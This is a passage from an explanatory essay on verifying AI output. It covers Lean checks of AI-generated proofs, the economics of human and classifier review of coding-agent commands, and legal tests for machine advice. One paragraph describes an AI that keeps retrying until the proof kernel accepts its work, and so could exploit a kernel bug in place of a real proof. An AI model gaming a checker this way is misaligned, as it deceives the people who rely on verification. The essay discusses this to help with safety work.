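Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein scanned every source file for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, compiled all 175,187 files and listed the axioms. Rubinstein then rechecked the files with Lean's kernel and ran a second kernel, nanoda, which checked the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations that the results depend on. None of these checks found an error.

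The checks are quick for a proof of this size. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a checker called con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds using 64 threads. Sutherland also published the files, so anyone with a computer that has about 100 GB of memory can repeat the check.

Compiling a Lean proof can also run code, so a proof that the kernel accepts could still damage the computer that compiles it, for example by wiping a home directory as Guillemot's cleanup script did. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox because AI-generated code "can in theory delete all your files". For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities ran the validity checks on an exported copy that contains no code to run, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere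 with the checkers.

Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Rubinstein and Sutherland used Claude Code to run their checks. Shared blind spots are still much less of a concern here than when one language model reviews another's work, because the checkers follow fixed rules, other people wrote some of them, and dozens of people got the same export.

### When a kernel accepts a false proof

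Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. In July 2026, two checkers both accepted a false proof.

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture that passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the checker nanoda. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that two unrelated bugs let it through. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a definition, and the false proof filled that part with something the old nanoda also accepted. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after the bug was reported to them. The nanoda bug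 had been fixed a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy should have caught the error.

Lawrence Paulson, the creator of a rival proof assistant, complained in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error of this kind after a kernel missed it. That is a fair criticism of the checkers' record, but such errors have been rare. Independent checkers also make bugs harder to exploit, because a false proof has to get past all of them.

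An AI that retries until the kernel accepts its work might find a bug in the kernel instead of a proof. The kernel would then catch a smaller share of bad proofs than its record on honest mistakes suggests. Joachim Breitner, the Lean developer who supervised con-leche, takes this possibility seriously, but he reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

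Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean cuts up text, which made a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem appear with blue checkmarks. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's proof. A successful compile was therefore not enough on its own, and it was important that nanoda, written in a different language, also accepted the exported proof.

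### What the shorter version changed

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Volunteers had tried to shrink the original by deleting unused code, but they removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

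The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. Jay reports that the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory, which lets many more people check it. Reading it at ten lines a minute would take just over three working weeks instead of 14 years.

Rubinstein found that the compact version compiles, uses the same three axioms and passes six kernels. The five statements are worded identically in both releases, but the releases use different versions of Mathlib, so the same words could in principle have slightly different meanings. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions match but some lower-level ones differ. *The Twenty Lines* notes that nobody had formally shown the two versions to be equivalent.

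The shorter proof mainly helps people who want to understand why the hypothesis is true. Anyone who only wants to know whether it is true still has to read the same few lines. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page draft written with AI help before the shorter version appeared, relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians had good reason to accept the theorem before any of them could explain the whole proof.

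### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers were later withdrawn because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena.

This is weak evidence that Lean catches such mistakes. If all three papers failed because of the same error, they count as one case, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code anyway. A better reason to expect Lean to help is that its kernel will normally reject a step with the wrong sign.

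The presence of Lean code also doesn't mean that the kernel checked a paper's main claim. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily conclude that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

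Even if the Lean code proves the right theorem, the written proof can be wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that an AI can change an argument while translating it into Lean, and that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't match the written one. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or build on its method, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because a valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough to establish it. Alpöge avoided the problem by releasing no written proof.

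### How far this carries over to ordinary software

If programmers write a program's specification in a formal language, they can also prove that the program meets it. For example, Claude wrote the checker con-leche and a proof that anything the checker accepts has a consistent interpretation in set theory, so the checker can't accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof.

De Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that this rules out programming mistakes in the checker without slowing it down. It doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, or in the supporting software it runs on. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

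This is impressive, but con-leche was an unusually good candidate. Logicians can define exactly what a proof checker must do, and Breitner supervised the work closely. He had also spent weeks on an earlier design that turned out to be too slow.

An ordinary web application is harder to specify. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site written entirely in Lean. The developer defined success as passing the project's official tests and proved only a few properties of the code. The developer concludes that such an app can be partly correct by construction.

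Even a simple specification can leave out a requirement. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. With both conditions, it is complete, and it is easier to read than most sorting programs.

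A specification would help less with the club billing function in the experiment with planted faults. It would have to define the total as the approved charges minus the refunds, which almost repeats the code. Someone who forgot about refunds when checking the code could forget them in the specification too. If an AI wrote both, it could make the same mistake in each, and the proof would still succeed.

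Proofs are more promising for short rules about what a program must never do. The rule "This script never deletes anything outside the temporary folder" is much easier to read than the script, and a proof of it might have saved Guillemot's files. A proof that the title of a problem report never runs as a command would have ruled out the Snowflake flaw. Such a proof covers every input, including those an attacker would choose.

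But a proof about a script depends on a formal description of how the computer handles files. If the description leaves out links between folders, the script could still follow a link and delete something outside the temporary folder. The rule also permits the script to delete everything inside that folder. To prove that the script will delete nothing valuable, the owner would first have to specify which files are valuable, and that could take as long as checking the files by hand.

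## How courts have separated instructions from information

Long before language models could write scripts, courts had to decide whether ready-to-use output, such as a trading signal, a flight chart or a credit score, was only information for a person to consider. Their answers depended on different factors, including what the output looked like, how the seller expected people to use it, how much people relied on it and whether they could check it.

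### A program that told customers when to trade

The main American case is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The case was about Recurrence, a system for trading currency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a currency at a set price on a later date. The first two versions of Recurrence were books and the other three were software.

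Customers fed live prices for Swiss franc or Japanese yen futures into the program. It displayed instructions on when to buy or sell, at what price, and where to cut losses and take profits. Customers only had to phone a broker and read the order off the screen. The seller, AVCO, told them to "follow the signals with no second-guessing", and said in one advertisement that they needed a "lack of ego".

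AVCO took in more than $4 million. It advertised that the program had turned $10,000 into $544,704, but its figures came from simulated trades. People who followed the program's trading instructions lost substantial sums.

The federal regulator of futures trading sued AVCO and its owner, Anthony Vartuli. The fraud charges raised no serious constitutional problem, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertisements. But the regulator also accused AVCO of failing to register as a trading adviser. Vartuli argued that the signals were speech, and a law that requires people to register before they speak is very hard to justify under the First Amendment.

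The Second Circuit disagreed. Its reasoning had four steps:

1. The Constitution protects speech for particular reasons, such as the pursuit of truth, personal autonomy and democracy. Some uses of language have nothing to do with them.
2. AVCO sold Recurrence as an automatic system with "NOTHING to interpret", and expected customers to make no decisions of their own.
3. Signals used in this way cause action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient".
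4. Recurrence as AVCO sold it was therefore not materially different from a program that placed the trades electronically. The customer was only a conduit.

The government could therefore require AVCO to register. The fourth step resembles the earlier point that, if nobody checks, a system limited to `report` must be as reliable as one that uses `execute`.

The court based its ruling on how AVCO sold the program and did not measure how people used it. It accepted that some buyers doubtless treated the signals as information or advice, and that for them the signals might well be protected speech. AVCO had argued at trial that the regulator's evidence of poor results was flawed because customers hadn't followed the system. If that was true, customers were fairly often using their own judgment. The case is therefore a good legal precedent but poor evidence of how closely people follow a machine's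 instructions.

The same distinction led the court to hold the trial judge's injunction partly unconstitutional. The injunction barred AVCO and Vartuli from acting as trading advisers unless they registered, so it would have covered Recurrence even if they published it as an academic commentary on the markets. The appeal judges sent the case back so that the trial judge could limit the injunction to automatic trading systems. They also cautioned that they weren't removing protection from instructions in general, such as a doctor's orders to a patient. One of the three judges agreed only with the result on these points and thought the court should have avoided the constitutional questions.

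### How later cases limited the ruling

The Second Circuit decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* in 2001. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program called DeCSS on its website. The program removed the encryption from DVDs so that people could copy the films. Eight film studios sued under a law against distributing such tools, and Corley argued that computer code is speech.

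The court read *Vartuli* narrowly, saying that the ruling had depended on AVCO's marketing and the use AVCO intended for the program, so it didn't remove protection from programs in general. A programmer who communicates with a computer is never engaged in protected speech, and one who communicates with a program's user may or may not be. But code that informs another programmer can be speech. The judges pointed out that a recipe is still speech even though it calls for an oven.

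Corley still lost, because the court allowed the government more freedom to regulate what code does than the information it conveys. It reasoned that a recipe can't produce anything until somebody understands it, decides to use it and cooks, whereas code can take effect after "a single click of a mouse". Some computer scientists who supported Corley had argued that code is as passive as a cake recipe until somebody runs it. The judges accepted that somebody has to run it, but didn't think such a brief action turned the program into pure speech.

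This is close to the difference between an explanation of how to free up disk space and the command `docker volume prune -af`. But the court was also worried that DeCSS would spread around the world almost instantly and that people would certainly use it to copy films. A cleanup script on one laptop doesn't pose those risks, so the ruling doesn't show that a single click is decisive in every case.

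In a note, the judges observed that rudimentary programs could already turn an English description into code. They expected computers to become increasingly able to execute instructions written for people, and saw this as another reason to treat code as speech. Coding agents can now do this. A plan in plain English can be both an explanation for the person who approves it and an instruction to the agent that carries it out. That makes the contrast between recipes and programs harder to apply, because the wording alone doesn't show which one a text is.

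In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, took a stricter view of code in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Defense Distributed wanted to share computer files for 3D-printing guns, which New Jersey restricts. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code only if the person invoking the amendment shows that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates ideas, so purely functional code is not covered.

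To decide, a court has to look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates. Expected use, which was central to *Vartuli*, is only part of this inquiry. Defense Distributed had described its files as stores of information that "do not self-execute", but it lost because its complaint didn't explain well enough what the files were or what they expressed.

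Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only if there are further signs of expression. Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that in September the Court told New Jersey's attorney general to respond.

### A mushroom guide and a flight chart

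In another group of American cases, courts considered whether strict product liability covered harm caused by faulty information in things people read. Under this rule, the seller of a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the seller was careful.

In the Ninth Circuit case *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They said the book misled readers about how to identify the deadliest species, and sued the publisher, which had neither written nor edited it.

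The court ruled against the injured readers, holding that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. It feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The readers proposed limiting such liability to books that give instructions for dangerous physical activities, but the judges didn't think they could draw a clear line between a book on how to exercise and one on how to live a good life. They also held that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate.

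The readers' better argument was that courts had already treated flight charts as products. Jeppesen publishes charts that pilots use to navigate and land, and the Ninth Circuit cited four cases against the company. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) followed an airliner crash near Las Vegas. The chart's words and figures were correct, but its drawings of the approach from above and from the side appeared to share a scale when their scales differed by a factor of five. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), the chart left out the highest land around the landing site.

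The judges in *Winter* distinguished the charts because they were "highly technical tools" that showed technical data in graphic form. They compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. A compass that leads its user over a cliff can be a defective product. The judges added that software might be another example if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed." That remark supports treating a faulty script as a product, but it was tentative, and the case did not involve software.

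A pilot landing in cloud has to act on a chart immediately, while someone with a basket of mushrooms can consult another book or an expert. That would be a good reason to treat charts and mushroom guides differently, but the judges in *Winter* didn't rely on it. The Third Circuit came closer to this reasoning when it compared code to navigational charts and quoted the legal scholar Robert Post, who thinks charts fall outside the First Amendment because they invite people to depend on them.

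The mushroom case counts against the idea that prose encourages inspection. The readers had to find the mushrooms, compare them with the guide's descriptions, take them home and cook them. None of these steps protected them, because they had bought the guide to supply the knowledge they would have needed to notice an error in it.

### When a credit score is a decision

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having software produce a score and leaving the decision to someone else. The EU Court of Justice ruled on such an arrangement in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* in December 2023.

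SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A loan applicant who had been refused by a bank asked SCHUFA what information it held about them and how it had used that information. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information to lenders, which made the decisions.

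The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection, because if only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank might not know enough about the method to explain it.

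The ruling doesn't prohibit credit scores. An agency can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the agency relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

SCHUFA's official role as a supplier of information didn't protect it, because the Court looked at what lenders did with the score. But the Court did not specify how heavily lenders must rely on the score, and refusal rates are an imperfect measure of that reliance. As with permission prompts, a bank that nearly always follows the score may still be reading every file. A better test would be to give loan officers identical files with different scores and see how often their decisions change.

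### Whether a doctor could check the recommendation

Under US law, software that supports decisions by health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals from tests and sensors, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a professional. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any of these conditions remains a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it.

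The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, issued on January 29, replaced one from earlier that month. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses and how they developed and tested it. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data about the particular patient. The guidance isn't legally binding, so a developer can meet the condition in another way.

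The FDA also doesn't consider the fourth condition met if the software is for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from things like weight, smoking and blood pressure. But if the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains under FDA oversight, even though the output is still an estimate of risk.

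According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance also added the level of automation to the factors the FDA considers under this condition. The agency is concerned about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and expects the bias to get worse when people are in a hurry.

The form of the output still has some effect, because a list of treatment options can meet the third condition but a specific directive fails it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version of the guidance had attracted criticism. Under the new version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the conditions. This seems sensible, since adding bad options to a list wouldn't make the good one safer.

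The rule depends on whether doctors are meant to be able to check, not on whether they do. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, doctors could check every draft and still missed most of the errors.

### Software in the EU's new product rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly makes software a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. The maker can therefore be liable for a defect without having been careless. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

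Information is still not a product under the directive. The preamble's examples include the contents of e-books and media files and "the mere source code of software". The Court of Justice took a similar view under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a severe skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

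The directive does treat a digital manufacturing file, such as a design for a 3D printer, as a product. These files contain the information a machine needs to make an object automatically. This is much closer to how courts have treated flight charts than to how they treated the mushroom guide.

A script written by a chatbot is harder to classify because it is source code while the user reads it and working software once the user runs it. An injured person might avoid the problem by claiming that the chatbot itself was defective, but courts have not yet decided how the directive applies to such a claim.

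Whether a product is defective depends on how safe people are entitled to expect it to be, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. If a company can foresee that people will run scripts unread, a label telling them to review the code may not protect it from liability. According to the preamble, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. A court can still reduce the compensation if the user's fault contributed to the damage.

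The directive covers the destruction of data, except data that people use for professional purposes. It might therefore cover some of the personal files in Guillemot's home directory, but presumably not the DataTalks.Club database.

### Applying the tests to one program

Suppose a program suggests drug doses to hospital doctors. It shows the guideline and the patient data behind each dose, and the seller tells doctors to check both. The doctors have plenty of time to do so but accept nearly every dose without checking either. Clicking "Approve" sends the order to the pharmacy.

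The legal tests answer different questions, so no court would apply all of them to this program. But borrowing the main consideration from each gives different results:

| What the test looks at | Source | How the dose program would look |
|---|---|---|
| Form: how much a person must understand and do before the output takes effect | *Corley* | Like code, because one click is enough |
| Form: technical tool or expression of ideas | *Winter* and the Jeppesen cases | Like a flight chart |
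| Expected use | *Vartuli* | Like information, because the seller tells doctors to check |
| Actual reliance | *SCHUFA* | Like a decision, because doctors follow it almost every time |
| Chance to check | FDA | Like support for the doctor's judgment, because the doctor has the time and the evidence |

If the hospital started using the program in emergencies, doctors would have less chance to check its output, even though the form of the output stayed the same. If the seller advertised that doctors never needed to review a dose, the expected use would change. The FDA's answer could also change, because its rule depends in part on whether the developer intends doctors to rely primarily on the software.

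Actual reliance comes closest to the catch rate, but the hospital would have to plant wrong doses in a safe test to measure the catch rate itself.

### Liability and required trust

Who is liable to pay when something goes wrong depends partly on considerations that have little to do with how much trust is required, such as protecting free speech and deciding who can best bear the cost.

The publisher of the mushroom guide owed the injured readers nothing, even though anyone who eats what a guide calls safe needs it to be almost never wrong about deadly species. Conversely, under strict liability a company may have to pay for a defect even if the defect was so rare that the product was well worth using.

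Liability can still make systems more reliable, because a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to reduce it. It can also encourage a company to warn users to check everything, but users will catch more errors only if they act on the warning.

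## What the cases share and where they differ

Researchers have measured a catch rate for only three of the eight artifacts in the table below. The highest and lowest rates are both for a single command, which a classifier checked in one case and a person checked in the other.

| Artifact | Nominal role of the AI | Who or what checks it | Measured catch rate | Delay before effect | Can anyone undo it? |
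|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's command | Proposes a step for the user to allow | User or classifier | 13.6% (users), 89% (classifier) | None after approval | Often only from backups |
| Generated function | Assists a programmer | Programmer and tests | 39% | Until an input triggers the fault | The code, yes; its effects, sometimes |
| Terraform plan | Writes the configuration behind the plan | User | None | Seconds to minutes | Deleted data, only from backups |
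| GPT-5's plate design | Designs experiments for a research team | Program with fixed rules | None | Until the robots run the plate | No, but the loss is mostly materials and time |
| Draft court order | Helps a lawyer or a judge's staff | Judge, then the losing side | None | Little after signature | Usually, by correction or appeal |
| Draft reply to a patient | Helps a doctor | Doctor | About 33% | Until the patient acts on it | Only if somebody notices in time |
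| StrongDM's software | Writes the software | Hidden scenarios that a language model judges | None | Until release | The team can replace the code but can't undo a break-in |
| Lean proof | Finds and writes the proof | Kernel and independent checkers | None | None | Yes, by withdrawing the result |

The catch rates come from different people and different faults, so they can't be used to rank the checks. The last two columns can also matter more than the catch rate. A judge may easily miss an invented citation, but the losing side has months to find it and an appeal court can set the order aside. A user who misses a bad command may be unable to catch it later or undo it.

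A check catches a fault only if it stops the fault from taking effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that prevents the action. Grigorev noticed that Terraform was creating a hundred resources too many, but only after it had started creating them.

### A formula for required trust

The formula used so far, *h* ≤ *t* / (1 − *c*), limits how often harmful output takes effect, but a deleted database counts the same as a wasted plate. To account for severity, let *L* be the average loss when one harmful output takes effect, and *T* the highest average loss per use that people will accept.

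A share *h* of the outputs is harmful, a share 1 − *c* of those gets past the check, and each one that does costs *L*. The average loss per use is therefore *h*(1 − *c*)*L*. It stays within *T* if

*h* ≤ *T* / ((1 − *c*)*L*).

The earlier limit *t* is the same thing as *T*/*L*.

As an invented example, say that a developer accepts an average loss of one cent per command, and that a bad command would cost $5,000:

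| Check | How much it relaxes the demand | Tolerable rate of bad commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 time | 1 in 500,000 |
| Users who catch 13.6% | 1.16 times | 1 in 432,000 |
| Classifier that catches 89% | About 9 times | 1 in 55,000 |

The middle column is 1 / (1 − *c*), which rises slowly at first and then very fast. Raising a catch rate from 13.6% to 23.6% relaxes the demand by only another 13%, while raising it from 89% to 99% relaxes it elevenfold. Training people to be slightly better readers therefore achieves little when they start from a low catch rate.

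Reducing the loss from a bad command can help more than either check. If the agent can reach only a spare folder and a bad command would cost $50, the limit is 1 in 5,000 even when nobody checks, which is eleven times looser than the limit for the exposed machine with the classifier.

### What the formula assumes

The formula uses an average loss, so it assumes that a check catches cheap and expensive faults equally often. If 90 of 100 faults would cost $10 each and the other ten would cost $10,000 each, a check that stops all the cheap faults and none of the expensive ones has a catch rate of 90%, but it prevents $900 of a possible $100,900 in losses.

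It also assumes that the catch rate measured in a test applies in use. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a team whose usual faults resemble the ones that were hard to catch would catch far fewer than the average of 39%. People may hand riskier work to an agent once a classifier monitors it, in which case the check itself raises *h* and *L*.

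Averages are also a poor guide to irrecoverable losses. If one leak would bankrupt a company, it shouldn't accept the risk merely because the average loss per use is small.

Finally, the formula ignores false alarms. A check that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but is useless. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) gives a realistic example. The pipeline's developers planted 65 defects in changes to scientific code and prepared 69 changes without planted defects. Each change went through automatic checks, and then a second AI model reviewed it.

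Together the checks stopped 64 of the 65 planted defects. At that rate, the code-writing model could produce defects 65 times as often as it could without the checks, and the same number would get through. But the reviewing model also rejected 40 of the 69 changes without a planted defect, mostly because it judged their tests incomplete. Most of these objections named real weaknesses, though they still took work to resolve. If each took a person five minutes at $60 an hour, the check would cost about $2.90 per such change. That may be cheap for a published scientific result, but it would make no sense for a command with an expected loss of one cent.

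### Adding the chance of undoing the damage

Let *u* be the chance that somebody notices the harm in time and can reverse it, and *R* the cost of doing so. The average loss then falls from *L* to

(1 − *u*)*L* + *uR*.

If the developer can restore the files from backups nine times out of ten, at a cost of $100 each time, the average loss falls from $5,000 to $590. The tolerable rate of bad commands is then 1 in 59,000 without any check, nearly as high as with the classifier and no backups. With both the classifier and backups, it is about 1 in 6,500.

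A high *u* requires both a way to reverse the damage and someone who notices it. A programmer can correct a billing function in a minute, but club members may pay the wrong amount for a year before anybody complains. A doctor can send a second message to the child's parents, but only after realising the first one was wrong.

The recovery method also has to survive the failure. Jarmak describes an incident in which the agent could access both the main data and the recovery data, and Grigorev's automatic backups had the same weakness. Such backups might protect against most mistakes but be useless against a command that deletes everything, so a single average value of *u* would be misleading.

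Anthropic considered reversibility when it graded the harm in flagged coding sessions. On its scale, a 0 was a fully reversible action inside the user's workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Backups can't undo a leak, because the recipients still have the code. A developer may therefore need very different levels of trust to let AI-generated code delete files and to let it send them.

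### Why people may be right not to read

Skipping the check can be sensible. In another invented example, a command has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss, and a user who reads it would catch the problem half the time. Reading the command therefore saves 25 cents on average. If reading takes 20 seconds and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, it costs 33 cents, so the user is better off not reading.

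Small changes reverse the answer. Reading a command would be worthwhile if it took less than 15 seconds, or if more than one command in 7,500 were dangerous. People who are worse at spotting dangerous commands have less reason to read carefully. A user who catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands gains less than 7 cents from reading each command, which justifies spending about four seconds on it.

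An automatic check also reduces the value of reading. If a classifier has already stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, and the user would catch half of the rest, reading is worth less than 3 cents, so telling people to read everything as well would mostly waste their time.

Herley (2009) makes this argument about computer security advice in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. In one of his examples, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that prevents the attack completely is worth at most about one second of each user's day. He estimated that if everyone spent a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid fake sites, their time would be worth about 100 times as much as all the losses from those sites.

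Herley compares the cost of more checking with the losses that remain, which is the right comparison for new advice. The checking people already do may still be worthwhile, since losses might be much higher without it. Advice about web addresses also applies to everyone all the time, whereas a coding agent can limit its approval requests to actions that could do real damage.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents that help scientists run large computations. Agents can read logs and documentation without asking, and can edit files in the user's project folders. They always have to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agents' permissions. They also have to ask before submitting a computation.

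Dropping prompts about harmless actions makes the remaining ones more worth reading. If 19 of every 20 prompts in the invented example concern actions that can't do serious harm, and the system stops asking about them, each remaining prompt carries a 1-in-500 risk. Reading one is then worth $5, if the user still catches half the dangerous ones and the system never exempts a dangerous action. The developers of PegasusAI Studio don't report how many dangerous actions their users catch.

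People do seem to weigh whether to check in roughly this way. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low or they were in a hurry. One said they would not directly use the AI's output for a high-value task. Another said they checked the system's work at first, but once they knew it was doing a good job, "then I become mindless".

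A good record is weak evidence about rare faults. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a user has a 97% chance of seeing no dangerous command among 300. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is still 74%. The user can hardly tell these two rates apart from experience, but reading a command is worth 25 cents at the lower rate and $2.50 at the higher one. The decision not to read may be reasonable, but it often rests on a guess about how common dangerous commands are.

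Users may be equally wrong about how many errors they catch. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported this less often, which suggests that reading helps, although they may also be more skilled. The bugs may have been minor enough to tolerate. The survey did not measure how much harm they caused, so it cannot show whether the other 75% were making a sensible choice.

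### When somebody else bears the loss

The calculation changes if the user doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose the bad command would cost the user $5,000 and the user's customers another $20,000. Reading the command is worth $1.25 to the user and customers together, far more than the 33 cents it costs. But it is worth only 25 cents to the user, so a user who considers only their own interests won't read it.

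In most of the professional cases, the harm falls mainly on someone other than the professional. A misleading reply harms the patient more than the doctor, and the judge's signature in the Georgia case mainly harmed the wife. Professional duty and the threat of punishment give doctors and judges other reasons to read what they send or sign, but the harm itself gives them fairly little reason to.

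Finding a fault can leave the person who finds it worse off. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how much of a task to give to an AI and how closely to check the result. A worker who detects an error has to redo the task, which takes effort beyond the checking itself. The model separates the worker's interests from the institution's. An employee whose pay depends on the number of finished tasks might prefer not to discover that a draft is wrong, even if the employer would pay for the correction.

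Companies face a similar problem. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), competing firms don't account for the full social cost of unverified AI output. Each firm balances its spending on verification against only the liability it faces. If that liability is close to zero, the firm spends as little on verification as is feasible.

Companies may sometimes check more than is best for society. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who pay for verification so that their AI agents do useful work instead of chasing a score. Without a risk common to many firms, the owners in the model buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would leave society better off. With a common risk, verification also makes losses less likely. Starting from the owners' own choice, moving some money from AI capacity to verification helps even when simply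 adding verification doesn't.

Both papers are theoretical, so neither shows how much checking real companies do. Together they suggest that it matters a great deal whether a failure stays inside the company. A firm that deletes its own test data can be left to decide how carefully to check, but the case for outside pressure is much stronger when a firm's unread code guards other companies' systems.

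Outside pressure can fall on someone other than the person who clicks. Herley points out that American banks covered nearly all online fraud losses, and that federal rules limited a customer's share to $50 if they reported the loss within two days. This gave the banks good reason to detect fraud automatically and left customers little reason to study web addresses. The same arrangement could suit coding agents, because the company that supplies the agent can run a classifier on every command, which takes much less effort than having each user read them.

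### Displays that tell pilots what to do

Some of the best evidence that the format of advice matters comes from an aviation experiment in Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). The experiment compared two displays for pilots whose aircraft were collecting ice. A *status display* showed where the ice was, while a *command display* gave instructions for responding.

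The difference matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. A pilot with a status display has to work out which response is needed. A command display removes that step, much as `docker volume prune -af` saves a user from deciding what to delete.

The researchers divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display, another had a command display, and the third had neither. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

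Both displays helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no display at all, and the harm was particularly large with command displays. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give the share of cases that ended in a stall, with both displays combined:

| Information | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No display | 30% |
| Accurate display | 18% |
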